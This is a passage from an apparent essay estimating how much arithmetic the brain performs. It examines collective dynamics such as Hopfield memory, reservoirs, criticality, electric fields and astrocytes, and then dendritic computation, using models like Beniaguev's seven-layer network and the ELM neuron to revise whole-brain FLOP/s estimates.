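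Emergence alone therefore doesn't raise an operation count, but collective dynamics could still matter. The count might leave out some of the interactions that produce them, or a simulation might need very short time steps to reproduce them accurately. Collective dynamics might also let the brain solve a problem with fewer parts than an engineer would expect.

### A network that settles into a memory

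The standard example of useful collective behaviour is an associative memory network that John Hopfield described in 1982. It stores each memory across multiple neurons. Krotov and Hopfield (2020) explain in *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* that an associative memory can retrieve a whole memory from a large enough part of it.

Take 1,000 neurons, each connected to all the others and each in a state s of +1 or −1. A memory is a pattern ξ of 1,000 such values. To get the weight between neurons i and j, you multiply their values in each stored pattern, add up the results and divide by the number of neurons:

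w_ij = (1/1,000) × Σ ξ_i ξ_j

Neurons that usually agree in the stored patterns get a positive weight, and neurons that usually disagree get a negative one. To recall a memory, you start the network in a damaged version of it. Each neuron then adds up its weighted inputs and takes the sign of the total:

s_i = sign(Σ w_ij s_j)

Hopfield showed that updating the neurons one at a time never increases a quantity he called the energy, −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j. The energy falls until no update changes the network's state, and the stored patterns are local minima of the energy.

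Suppose the network stores 50 random patterns and starts with 200 neurons in the wrong state. The correct pattern contributes (800 − 200)/1,000 = 0.6 to each neuron's input, in the right direction. The other 49 patterns add random interference with a standard deviation of about 0.22, which outweighs the 0.6 for only three or four neurons. One sweep through the network therefore corrects nearly all the errors, a second very probably corrects the rest, and a third confirms that nothing changes. Each sweep takes about 1,000 × 1,000 = 10^6 operations, counting a multiplication and an addition together as one, so the three sweeps take about 3 × 10^6.

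In a physical network, all the neurons sum their inputs at once rather than in sweeps, and with a membrane time constant of 10 milliseconds, they might settle in about 30 milliseconds. A processor that does 10^9 operations per second, one after another, takes only 3 milliseconds for this example. With 100,000 fully connected neurons, however, three sweeps take 3 × 10^10 operations, or 30 seconds on the same processor, while the physical network might still settle in about 30 milliseconds. The physical network gains this speed by working in parallel, but digital hardware can do that too, and the V100 could in principle complete the same three sweeps in under a millisecond.

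The standard count covers all the operations the physical network does. If half of the 1,000 neurons fire at 50 Hz during the 30 milliseconds the network takes to settle, they produce 750 spikes and about 750,000 synaptic events. The 3 × 10^6 operations come to four per event, well within the usual allowance of 1 to 100. Carlsmith likewise argues that if a network with fixed weights holds a short-term memory in its pattern of firing, the budget for synapses and firing decisions already covers it.

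A simulation could also follow the voltages down into the valley in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, which would take 300 sweeps instead of three and end in the same pattern. The extra detail would matter only if other cells used the intermediate states. Fast settling also doesn't show that the network has searched all the possibilities, since it can get stuck in a valley that isn't the deepest.

### Computing with ripples

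Cortex may also compute without settling into a stable state. Maass, Thomas Natschläger and Henry Markram proposed this in *Real-Time Computing Without Stable States* (2002), an early work on what is now called reservoir computing. They compared a network to a liquid. After several stones fall into a pond, the ripples depend for a while on when and where each one landed. Similarly, activity in a network with many feedback connections carries a mixed trace of the latest input and earlier ones.

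A simple version of the idea is:

x(t + 1) = f(W x(t) + W_in u(t))

y(t) = W_out x(t)

Here u is the input, x is the activity of all the neurons in the network (the reservoir), and y is the output. The function f is nonlinear, such as a threshold. W and W_in can be random and stay fixed during training, which adjusts only W_out, the weights of a readout that adds up the reservoir's activity.

Suppose the task is to report whether the last two inputs, each +1 or −1, were different. No weighted sum of the two inputs can do this, but their product can, because it is −1 exactly when they differ. A nonlinear reservoir contains many random mixtures of recent inputs, which a readout can combine to approximate the product. Maass, Natschläger and Markram trained readouts to recognise spoken digits from the activity of 135 randomly connected, simulated spiking neurons.

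In 2003, Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka turned the comparison with a liquid into an experiment. They used motors to make ripples in a tank of water, filmed the surface, and trained a readout to do a task like the one above and to tell a spoken "zero" from a spoken "one". Unlike a hurricane, the tank could take a problem as input and return an answer. But simulating the water would take vastly more operations than comparing two inputs, so even when a physical system does compute, the number of operations needed to simulate it can be a poor measure of the computation.

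Reservoir computing makes learning easier, since only the readout needs training. It may also require fewer components, because the same neurons store recent inputs and process them, and many readouts can share one reservoir. But Herbert Jaeger, who independently developed a similar method, proved that a reservoir's total memory for past inputs can't exceed its number of units. A computer can run the same network with the same number of units. For a reservoir of 1,000 fully connected neurons, this takes about 10^6 operations per step, the same as one sweep of the Hopfield network.

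### Whether cortex works near a critical point

A reservoir is of little use if its ripples die out immediately or grow until they swamp everything. The hypothesis that cortex works near a critical point says that it stays close to the boundary between the two. Let σ, the branching ratio, be the average number of further spikes that each spike triggers. If σ is below 1, one initial spike leads on average to a cascade of this size:

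1 + σ + σ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − σ)

This gives 2 spikes for σ = 0.5, 10 for 0.9 and 50 for 0.98. When σ is above 1, some cascades grow until something stops them. When σ is exactly 1, cascades have no typical size, and in simple models the probability of a cascade of size s is proportional to s^(−3/2). This is a power law, so a given ratio of sizes always corresponds to the same ratio of probabilities.

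John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz looked for such cascades in *Neuronal Avalanches in Neocortical Circuits* (2003). They placed slices and cultures of rat cortex on grids of 60 electrodes and recorded local field potentials, which combine the electrical signals of many cells. Activity came in bursts separated by silence, and burst sizes followed a power law with an exponent close to −3/2. The branching ratio was close to 1. In their simulations, a ratio near 1 helped a network pass on information without its activity growing out of control.

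Power laws can also arise without a critical point. If bursts grow exponentially at a rate a and stop at random at a rate b, their sizes follow a power law with exponent −(1 + b/a), which is −3/2 when growth is twice as fast as stopping. Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe showed in 2010 that noise alone can produce distributions resembling power laws when researchers pick out the peaks that cross a threshold. If burst size is measured as the number of active electrodes, a grid of 60 electrodes covers less than two orders of magnitude, which makes it hard to distinguish a power law from other curves.

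Later researchers have used better tests, such as whether the sizes and durations of avalanches are related in the way theory predicts. Jens Wilting and Viola Priesemann (2018) corrected for the fact that electrodes sample only a small fraction of neurons, and estimated a branching ratio of about 0.98 in recordings from living animals, just below the critical point. Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew (2025), in *Is Criticality a Unified Setpoint of Brain Function?*, analysed 140 published datasets and argued that much of the disagreement comes from a choice of method. They think healthy brains tune themselves towards criticality. The evidence that cortex operates near a critical point now looks fairly good, but small differences in the ratio matter, because a cascade averages 50 spikes at 0.98 and 100 at 0.99.

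Because of that sensitivity, a simulated network would need well-tuned weights or a rule that keeps adjusting them. The standard count already includes the spikes in an avalanche through the average firing rate, however they cluster, and the sensitivity doesn't imply that they need more operations than other spikes.

### Very short time steps

Network behaviour can depend on details that hardly affect a single neuron. Carlsmith cites a 1998 study by David Hansel and colleagues, who found that simulations of integrate-and-fire networks sometimes need steps as short as 0.001 milliseconds to reproduce how the neurons synchronise. At five operations per step, simulating 10^11 neurons would take 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, above the top of his range.

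The problem comes largely from the method of simulation. A neuron's voltage crosses the threshold somewhere between two steps, but a simple program records the spike at the end of the step. These rounding errors can shift many spikes by enough to create or destroy synchrony. Hansel and colleagues also proposed estimating when the crossing occurs within the step, which takes a few extra operations per spike instead of a thousand times as many steps. Carlsmith also notes that the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith typically uses 1-millisecond steps in brain simulations that recognise digits and predict digit sequences.

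Tiny errors grow quickly in a chaotic simulation, but a machine probably doesn't need to reproduce a brain's exact spikes, as Izhikevich and Edelman's test with one altered spike suggested.

Some collective behaviour is largely insensitive to detail. In work Carlsmith describes, Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the crustacean stomach circuit. Versions with very different synapses and ion channels produced nearly the same rhythm. If an animal needs only the rhythm, a simulation doesn't have to match any one set of parameters and might not need to model neurons at all. Marder's objection about smooth transitions still applies, because two versions that share a rhythm may respond differently when conditions change.

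### Electric fields and travelling waves

Active neurons create weak electric fields in the surrounding tissue, and these fields slightly alter the voltages of other neurons. This effect, called ephaptic coupling, doesn't pass through synapses, so a count of synaptic events leaves it out.

Electric fields can affect neurons strongly enough to observe. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which a slow wave of activity crossed from one piece of hippocampus to another after researchers had cut them apart. Cancelling the electric field stopped the wave. In another experiment, fields changed the voltage of the cell body by less than 0.5 millivolts, only about a thirtieth of the usual gap between rest and threshold, but strongly affected when neurons fired, especially if the fields varied slowly. A neuron already close to threshold needs only a small change in voltage to fire. Both experiments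 used isolated tissue, though, and in a living brain the constant input from hundreds of synapses may mask such small effects. Zador thinks they are very unlikely to matter for information processing.

The computation needed to include fields depends mainly on how finely a simulation must represent them. A litre of brain contains 10^9 cubes 0.1 millimetres wide. If a program updated the field in each cube every millisecond, using 100 operations per update, it would need 10^14 FLOP/s. With cubes the width of a cell body, about 0.01 millimetres, it would need 10^17 FLOP/s. The coarser grid seems more reasonable for effects that both come from and act on many cells at once, and two of Carlsmith's experts expected the extra computation to be small for this reason.

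Most travelling waves don't need electric fields to carry them. Spikes take time to move along axons, so activity that starts in one place reaches nearby neurons before distant ones. Zachary Davis and colleagues reported in 2020 that marmosets were more likely to detect a faint target when a spontaneous travelling wave had put the relevant part of visual cortex in an excitable state. The group later showed that simulated spiking networks produce similar waves when their connections have realistic delays.

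The waves may therefore be useful, but a simulation with ordinary synapses and delays already produces them. If all that matters is how excitable each patch of cortex is at a given moment, a program could represent a wave by its speed, direction and strength. This would take far less computation than simulating the neurons that carry the wave.

### Astrocytes as a memory

Astrocytes are star-shaped glial cells whose thin branches wrap around synapses. When neurons release transmitter, astrocytes detect it and their calcium level rises. They can then release chemicals that affect the synapse. Some clearly contribute to behaviour. In zebrafish, according to a study Carlsmith cites, they accumulate evidence that the animal's actions aren't working and then make it change what it is doing. A slow running total like this would take little computation to imitate.

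Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2023), in *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory*, propose a much larger role for astrocytes. Their model builds on dense associative memory, a descendant of the Hopfield network. An ordinary Hopfield network has one weight for each pair of neurons, and with 1,000 neurons it can store only about 140 random patterns. A dense version can have a weight for each group of four neurons, which separates the memories much better. But an ordinary synapse connects only two neurons. In the model, each astrocyte process senses its own synapse and exchanges calcium with the other processes in the same cell. This links the two neurons at one synapse to the two at another, effectively creating a four-neuron synapse.

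For N neurons, the claimed capacity grows as N³. The network also has about N² synapses and N² astrocyte processes, so Kozachkov and colleagues conclude that memories per computing unit grow in proportion to N. The 2025 journal version, *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory*, makes the same claim and contrasts the network with an earlier design using extra neurons, in which memories per unit stay constant. In MIT News' *Overlooked cells might explain the human brain’s huge storage capacity*, the physiologist Maurizio De Pittà, who was not involved in the work, infers that such a network could in principle store any number of patterns, limited only by its size.

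The comparison looks different if we count connections instead of units. With N = 1,000, the capacity is of the order of 10^9 memories of 1,000 bits each, or 10^12 bits. The full model also has N⁴ = 10^12 weights between processes, so each weight stores about one bit. An ordinary Hopfield network stores about 0.14 bits per weight by the same count, which isn't very different, so nearly all the extra capacity comes from extra connections.

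Kozachkov and colleagues calculate that a network of N neurons can store about K = rN memories if each process connects to r others. To reach N³ with 1,000 neurons, every process would need a separately adjustable link to a million others. With ten links each, the network would store about 10,000 memories. If calcium simply diffuses between neighbouring branches, the lower figure seems much more realistic.

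The full version would greatly increase an operation count. Suppose the brain has 2 × 10^10 astrocytes that share its 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so each covers 5,000 to 50,000. Some estimates for a single astrocyte exceed a million, which would raise the number of links calculated here. Connecting every process in an astrocyte to every other would create 5 × 10^17 to 5 × 10^19 links in the whole brain. Even at one operation per link per second, the total would exceed the 10^17 FLOP/s at the top of Carlsmith's range. But at the higher figure, each link would have to fit in a cube about 27 nanometres wide, even if the brain contained nothing else.

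The simulations don't test the claimed capacity. In one, the network stored 25 images and retrieved four of them. In another, it learned to fill in images with about 40 per cent of their pixels missing, which showed that the model can work without the exact symmetries its mathematical theory assumes. Kozachkov and colleagues predict that blocking the spread of calcium inside astrocytes should badly impair recall, which experimenters could test. A positive result would show that astrocytes contribute to memory, but many simpler theories also predict that. To support the claim of large capacity, researchers would have to find dense and separately adjustable links between astrocyte processes.

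Some biological evidence supports the more modest role. *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity*, a 2025 review, describes experiments in which groups of astrocytes that were active during learning became active again during recall. These experiments don't establish how much the astrocytes store or whether the calcium links hold the memory.

Large capacities may not require astrocytes. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) describes a network with only standard synapses in which the number of stored memories grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons. Each memory activates several hidden neurons, which it shares with other memories. Fifty hidden neurons have 2^50, or about 10^15, possible combinations. But a network with far fewer than 10^15 weights can't store that many unrelated memories, so most of them must be combinations of shared pieces.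 This might suit a brain well, since many things people remember share parts. The network also adds no uncounted operations at the synapses.

### The ideal brain

The highest estimates from collective dynamics depend on a medium that may not exist. In *Elastic Nanocomputation in an Ideal Brain*, Softky (2014) imagines an elastic mesh, called simulatrix, that fills the spaces in the cortex. In his model, a synaptic event sends a tiny pressure wave through the mesh, and neurons fire when a large enough wave passes. Overlapping waves represent objects moving in three-dimensional space. He argues that such a brain could be between 10^8 and 10^64 times more efficient than one made only of neurons.

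His estimate for one wave divides a cube of mesh into N small volumes, with d of them along each side. A program adds the value in each volume to its 26 neighbours and takes 100 time steps to move the wave forward by one volume. The wave travels from the centre to the edge, a distance of d/2:

operations = N × 26 × 100 × d/2

This gives 1.3 × 10^7 FLOP for a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 and 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP for one of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000. If each of the brain's 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second started such a wave, simulating all the waves would take roughly 10^20 to 10^30 FLOP/s.

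Softky calls the mesh "fantastical and idealized" and says that its near invisibility could explain why nobody has found it. But it is also physically implausible, because waves would have to last for seconds or longer in a mesh with a spacing of about 10 nanometres. In water, sound with a wavelength of 20 nanometres fades within about one wavelength, and it is hard to see why waves would last so much longer in a wet molecular mesh.

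Suppose the mesh exists anyway. With a spacing of 10 nanometres, the larger cube is only 10 micrometres wide, about the size of a neuron's cell body. The estimate of 10^15 FLOP is therefore for one pulse crossing a space that size. If the wave matters only through its effect on neurons, a program needs just its arrival time and strength at each neuron. For a simple spherical wave, it can calculate both from the distance in a few operations. Softky also proposes that the mesh sharpens waves and stores traces of past ones, which would rule out such an easy formula. But the 10^15 comes from calculating the wave in a billion places, not from those features, and in nearly all of those places no neuron detects the wave.

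His comparison with neural networks is also less favourable to the mesh than it looks. He assumes that units connected only to their neighbours settle by diffusion, so the time grows as the square of the distance. This gives 1 second for a cube with 10 units per side and 10,000 seconds for one with 1,000. But neurons also have long-range connections, and the fully connected Hopfield network above needs no diffusion. His argument about energy is stronger, because holding a memory through continuous firing uses energy the whole time, whereas a stored physical change may need almost no power to maintain. However, synapses already provide that kind of storage.

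### Brains whose levels cannot be separated

In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru (2025) defend a broader view they call biological computationalism. They agree that brains compute but deny that brain computation can run unchanged on different hardware, as software can. In their account, brains combine discrete events such as spikes with continuous processes such as voltages and chemical gradients, and the need to save energy shapes the whole system. They also think the brain's levels are inseparable. Ion channels influence cells, cells influence networks, and network activity affects the cells and channels, so no single level contains the algorithm.

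Even when two levels influence each other, the higher one can often be described without all the detail of the lower. Molecules determine the pressure of a gas, and the pressure affects how the molecules move by pushing on a piston, yet an engineer can predict the piston's motion without tracking any of them. If the levels were completely inseparable, every operation count would be too low, because it would leave out some lower level that mattered. Whether a count is too low therefore depends on how much of the lower-level detail changes the behaviour at the higher level.

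Some molecular detail clearly affects what a brain does. A drug that blocks one type of ion channel can change behaviour completely, though a model might represent this by changing one parameter in every affected neuron, without simulating individual channels. The brain also replaces most of its proteins within days or weeks, while many memories last for years, so those memories can't depend on the exact state of particular molecules. Prinz's finding that many different versions of a model circuit produce the same rhythm also suggests that at least some network behaviour can be separated from the details below it. To show that a specific detail belongs in an operation count, people who think the levels are inseparable would need a task on which detailed models succeed and simplified ones fail, even after researchers have tuned the simplified models as well as they can.

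Milinkovic and Aru are mainly concerned with consciousness rather than performance. They think a digital system might imitate what a brain does without being conscious, because consciousness may require the right kind of physical process. If they are right, adding FLOP/s wouldn't make such a machine conscious, but the machine might still drive a car, prove a theorem or hold a conversation as well as a person can. Anyone who includes consciousness in machine equivalence would then need to know what the machine is made of and how its parts interact, as well as how fast it calculates.

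## How much arithmetic does one neuron need?

The largest gap between operation counts comes from disagreement about how much arithmetic one neuron needs. Simulating a neuron with Izhikevich's equations takes about 13,000 FLOP/s. A deep neural network fitted to a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, more than a million times as much. At that rate, a brain of 10^11 neurons would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The difference comes mainly from the dendrites, which the simplest models treat as wires that carry inputs to the cell body.

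### What happens in a dendrite

Most excitatory synapses release glutamate, which acts on two common types of receptor. AMPA receptors open their channels when glutamate binds. NMDA receptors also need the nearby membrane to be at a raised voltage already, because at rest a magnesium ion blocks the channel. A standard formula gives the unblocked fraction at a typical magnesium concentration, with V in millivolts:

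unblocked fraction = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.28 × e^(−0.08V))

About 1.3 per cent of the channels can conduct at −70 millivolts, and about 13 per cent can at −40. The force driving ions through them is weaker at −40, but the current is still more than five times as large.

Inputs that arrive close together on the same branch therefore strengthen each other's effect. The first few raise the local voltage, which unblocks NMDA channels, which raises the voltage further. If this feedback is strong enough, it produces a dendritic spike, a sudden electrical event that may stay within the branch. The same inputs spread over ten branches might not raise the voltage enough anywhere to start one. A point neuron, a model without dendrites, responds the same way in both cases because it only sums its inputs.

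NMDA channels also close slowly. *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell* (Moldwin and Segev, 2020) uses a detailed model of a rat neuron in which the decay time is 1.7 milliseconds for the AMPA conductance and 43 milliseconds for the NMDA conductance. The effect of an input can therefore depend on which inputs reached the same branch tens of milliseconds earlier.

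Dendritic spikes seem to be common in living animals. Carlsmith cites recordings in which dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during slow-wave sleep and ten times as often while the animals explored.

Some dendrites can compute functions that a threshold unit can't. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes experiments in which dendritic spikes were largest when the input only just reached threshold and smaller when it was stronger. A branch like this can respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, a function called exclusive or. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a program can compute this function in two operations, as (a − b)². So a neuron can be more capable than a threshold unit without needing much more arithmetic.

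### Evidence that small models are enough

Carlsmith cites a 2003 study in which Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues tried to predict the output of a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron. A one-layer network, which summed all the inputs and applied one nonlinear function, explained 82 per cent of the variance. A two-layer network, in which each dendritic subunit applied its own nonlinear function before the final sum, explained 94 per cent. The second layer therefore removed two thirds of the unexplained variance with little extra arithmetic.

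Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) needed even less arithmetic to predict the membrane potential of a model neuron from the upper layers of cortex, using inputs that resembled those in a living brain. Summing the inputs linearly and applying a single nonlinear function to the total gave over 90 per cent accuracy.

Both studies used simple models to predict more detailed models. Richard Naud and colleagues (2014) instead worked with real pyramidal neurons in brain slices, and injected fluctuating currents into both the cell body and the main upper dendrite. Their model had two compartments, one for each place. After they allowed for the cell's own unreliability, the model scored 72 per cent for predicting spike times, close to the best result of 76 per cent for current injected only into the cell body. This is encouraging, but two injected currents are a much simpler input than spikes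 at thousands of synapses.

In some cells, complicated physics may carry out quite simple mathematics. Carlsmith describes a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions. Researchers think its dendrites and cell body take logarithms, add and multiply. If they are right, a program can do the same calculation directly, without simulating the ion channels.

### The tree-structure argument

Dario Amodei suggested a more general reason to expect dendrites to need little computation. Much of what they do seems to amount to adding up a group of inputs and applying a nonlinear function to the sum. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more of these sums than there are inputs.

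Carlsmith illustrates this with 1,000 inputs, allowing one FLOP for each addition and ten for each nonlinear function. A point neuron then takes:

1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP

If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each branch adds up 100 inputs and applies its own function. The cell body then adds up the ten results and applies a final function:

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

The branches add only 11 per cent. In the extreme case, where every input has its own branch and nonlinear function, the total is about 11,000 FLOP, 11 times that of the point neuron. Ten FLOP per function is also a high estimate, since the most common function in artificial networks takes about one.

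The argument assumes that the functions are simple and that branches don't affect each other much. Dendritic spikes that travel through the tree complicate the second assumption, though the tree's shape still limits how branches can interact. Several of Carlsmith's experts found the argument plausible, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was sceptical.

It also counts an addition for every input at every time step in both models, whereas the standard operation count includes an input only when a spike arrives. If 1,000 synapses each receive spikes at 1 Hz, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond. An event-driven point neuron that updates its output every millisecond then needs only about 11 FLOP per step. A neuron with 100 branches that must each update every millisecond needs about 1,100. The branches now multiply the operation count by 100, which raises the total for 10^11 neurons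 from about 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

A program could avoid some of this work by leaving a quiet branch alone until its next spike, or by collecting the inputs over several milliseconds and then computing all the outputs for that period at once, as Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith. A branch in the middle of a dendritic spike would still need frequent updates. Many models also use far fewer than 100 branches. One of Carlsmith's experts recalled an estimate that about five subunits would be enough.

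### A seven-layer network for one neuron

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London got a very different result, released as a preprint in 2019 and published in 2021. They simulated in detail a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the rat cortex, one of the deeper layers. They sent random spikes to its synapses, recorded its voltage and output spikes every millisecond, and trained artificial neural networks to predict both from the input spikes.

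Ordinary fully connected networks failed to give a good fit. The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each. It was a temporal convolutional network, in which each channel takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activity over a recent stretch of time, here 35 milliseconds. Carlsmith counted the multiplications it performs for each simulated millisecond:

first layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million

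other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million

Carlsmith rounded the total up to 10 million multiplications per step. With an addition for each multiplication and 1,000 steps per second, this gives 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron and 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a brain of 10^11 neurons. Beniaguev told him the estimate looked about right. The whole-brain figure is twice the 10^21 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks the brain's tasks are unlikely to exceed.

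The network explained 94.6 per cent of the variance in the voltage. Its AUC for predicting spikes was 0.9911. AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher spike rating to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If a neuron fires once per second, a score of 0.9911 means that on average about nine of the 999 silent milliseconds get a higher rating than the one with the spike. Some of those may be near misses, just before or after the spike.

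When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA conductances from the simulated neuron, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough to match it. Most of the difficulty of matching the full neuron therefore came from the NMDA receptors.

This is consistent with the earlier success of two-layer models because the studies had different targets. *Dendrites and Efficiency* notes that the earlier ones predicted a neuron's average firing rate over time, while Beniaguev's group tried to predict individual spikes to the millisecond. How much arithmetic a neuron needs depends partly on whether the rest of the brain uses average firing rates or precise spike times.

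Treating every neuron as a convolutional network from the start gives nearly the same total, about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The reasoning is that a dendritic spike resembles max-pooling, a step in such networks that keeps only the strongest of several neighbouring signals. Each cell's dendrites are modelled as a filter covering its branches and five time steps. The filter has 3 × 4 × 5 entries for a granule cell, the most common type of neuron, and 10 × 1,000 × 5 for a Purkinje cell, a large neuron with about 100,000 synapses. Both are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that accounts for nearly all of the total.

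The agreement with Beniaguev's network is probably a coincidence. The same figures give the cerebellum about 10^13 synapses. Even if each received 200 spikes per second, 10^21 FLOP/s would allow 500,000 FLOP per synaptic event. The calculation bases its operation count on a resemblance between neurons and convolutional networks, without testing whether a smaller model would predict what the cell does.

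### Smaller models of the same neuron

Beniaguev's network shows that 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s is enough to imitate the simulated neuron to that accuracy, but not that this much is necessary. Beniaguev and colleagues said that a much smaller network might exist, and published their data so that others could look for one.

Early signs suggested that the network was larger than it needed to be. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, the network's performance had nearly stopped improving by four layers. Most of the first layer's arithmetic is also unnecessary. If each input receives one spike per second, only about 45 of the 44,730 values in the layer's 35-millisecond window represent spikes, and the rest are zeros. Skipping the zeros would remove nearly all of the first layer's arithmetic and more than half of the network's total.

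Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, used the same data and found a much smaller model. A convolutional network needs separate weights for each moment it looks back on. Their model, the ELM neuron, instead summarises the past in a few memory variables, each of which fades at its own rate:

m(t) = κ × m(t − 1) + λ × (1 − κ) × Δm(t)

Here m is a memory variable and κ is the fraction of it that remains after each step. For a time constant of 25 milliseconds and steps of 1 millisecond, κ is about 0.96. A small network calculates the proposed change Δm from the current inputs and the existing memories, and λ sets the strength of the update.

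The basic version needed about 53,000 parameters to match the accuracy of Beniaguev's network. A version called Branch-ELM first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as a stretch of dendrite might, and passes only the branch totals to the small network. With 45 branches and 15 memory variables, it had 5,329 parameters and scored 0.9915.

The arithmetic follows approximately from the number of parameters, since each is used about once per millisecond for a multiplication and an addition:

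| Model | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | 9.2 million | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
| LSTM (a standard recurrent network) | 266,000 | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^19 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 10^8 | 10^19 |
| Smallest adequate Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 10^7 | 10^18 |

The estimate falls by a factor of nearly 2,000 with no loss of accuracy. Beniaguev's network had already run about 2,000 times faster than the detailed simulation. By Carlsmith's very rough estimate, simulating a whole brain in that detail would take 10^24 FLOP/s. *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) discusses work that replaces detailed neuron models with artificial networks, which lets neuroscientists simulate large circuits faster.

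The small model still had to be nonlinear. Its accuracy fell significantly when Spieler and colleagues simplified how it combined inputs, and also fell when they ignored which synapses were neighbours. An accurate fit needed 10 to 20 memory variables, while Izhikevich's model has two. So dendrites matter for this neuron, but a few thousand parameters are enough to describe their effect.

A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron did much worse on the same data, with a score of 0.912. At that score, if a neuron fires once per second, the model would rate about 88 silent milliseconds higher than the one with the spike. This looks bad for the simplest models, but the comparison may be a little unfair. Spieler and colleagues suspect that the fitted model always stayed below its threshold and so never used its reset. They didn't test Izhikevich's model.

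### A new estimate for the whole brain

The 10^18 FLOP/s for Branch-ELM assumes that a program uses every synaptic weight every millisecond. More than half of the parameters are synaptic weights, and an event-driven program needs them only when spikes arrive. At 1 Hz, the 1,278 inputs would take about three additions per millisecond. The small network remains, with 60 inputs, 30 hidden units and 15 outputs:

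2 × (60 × 30 + 30 × 15) = 4,500 FLOP per millisecond

With a couple of hundred more for the memories and the output, this comes to about 4.7 × 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron, or 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons.

This treats every neuron as if it were a large pyramidal cell. More than half of the brain's neurons are granule cells, which have about four short dendrites and 15 synapses each. If only the 1.9 × 10^10 neurons of the cortex need the Branch-ELM, and Izhikevich's model is enough for the rest, the total is:

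1.9 × 10^10 × 4.7 × 10^6 + 7 × 10^10 × 13,000 ≈ 9 × 10^16 FLOP/s

Purkinje cells might need a much larger model, but there are only about 100 million of them. Even if each needed 100 times as much arithmetic as a cortical neuron, they would add about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Modelling dendrites in fair detail therefore gives an estimate of around 10^17 FLOP/s, at the top of Carlsmith's range for firing decisions. This is about 100 times his default estimate, but 20,000 times less than the figure from the seven-layer network.

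The new estimate rises with the accuracy required of the model. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, fitted ELM neurons of many sizes to the same simulated cell. The part of the error that a larger model could remove fell as a power law across a hundredfold range of sizes, with no obvious point at which the model was complete. The usual standard, an AUC of 0.991, comes from Beniaguev's work and not from evidence about how much error a brain can tolerate.

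The agreement between these models and the simulation also doesn't show that either matches a living cell. Druckmann told Carlsmith that detailed simulations leave things out too, and may not capture everything a neuron does. He also pointed out that some dendritic effects are strongest when inputs arrive at similar times and places. Random test inputs will seldom arrive this way, so a model could do well on them and still miss something that matters in a working brain.

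The simulated neuron also came from a rat. Ido Aizenbud and colleagues (2026) attribute the greater functional complexity of human cortical neurons to the shape of their dendrites and the nonlinearity of their synapses. If imitating a human neuron takes ten times as much arithmetic, the estimate for the cortex rises to about 10^18 FLOP/s. It would return to the original figure only if a human neuron took about 20,000 times as much arithmetic as the rat neuron.

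### Whether a neuron can do what its imitator can

Beniaguev's result doesn't show that each neuron is as capable as the seven-layer network needed to predict its output. Carlsmith points out that needing one system to predict another doesn't mean the second can do whatever the first can. For example, a hurricane can't do what the supercomputer used to predict it can do.

As a rough estimate, if a neuron has 1,278 synapses that each store 4.7 bits, its synaptic strengths hold about 6,000 bits. The network has 9.2 million adjustable weights, so training can make it compute a far greater variety of functions. A neuron can also change its excitability and the position of its synapses, but those changes would have to store a great deal of information to close the gap.

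Research on what single neurons can learn hasn't shown that they match deep networks. Spieler and colleagues cite studies in which model neurons told apart dozens or hundreds of input patterns. A plain threshold unit with 1,000 adjustable weights can in theory sort about 2,000 random patterns into two classes, so handling that many patterns doesn't require a more complex unit.

They also trained single ELM neurons to add two spoken digits, which took a larger model than imitating the pyramidal cell did. Real neurons probably can't use the same training method, so the result is weak evidence about what a living cell could learn. But it does suggest that a model just large enough to imitate the cell may not be powerful enough for tasks like this one.

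Complex neurons may still be useful in networks. Spieler and colleagues (2026) compared networks of many simple ELM neurons with networks of fewer, more complex ones, keeping the total number of parameters fixed. Neurons of intermediate complexity did best, both on the spoken-digit task and at predicting text one character at a time. With a layer four times as large, the best design for text changed from 512 neurons with 15 memory variables each to 1,024 neurons with 25. Intermediate complexity was also best when they fixed the number of FLOP instead of parameters.

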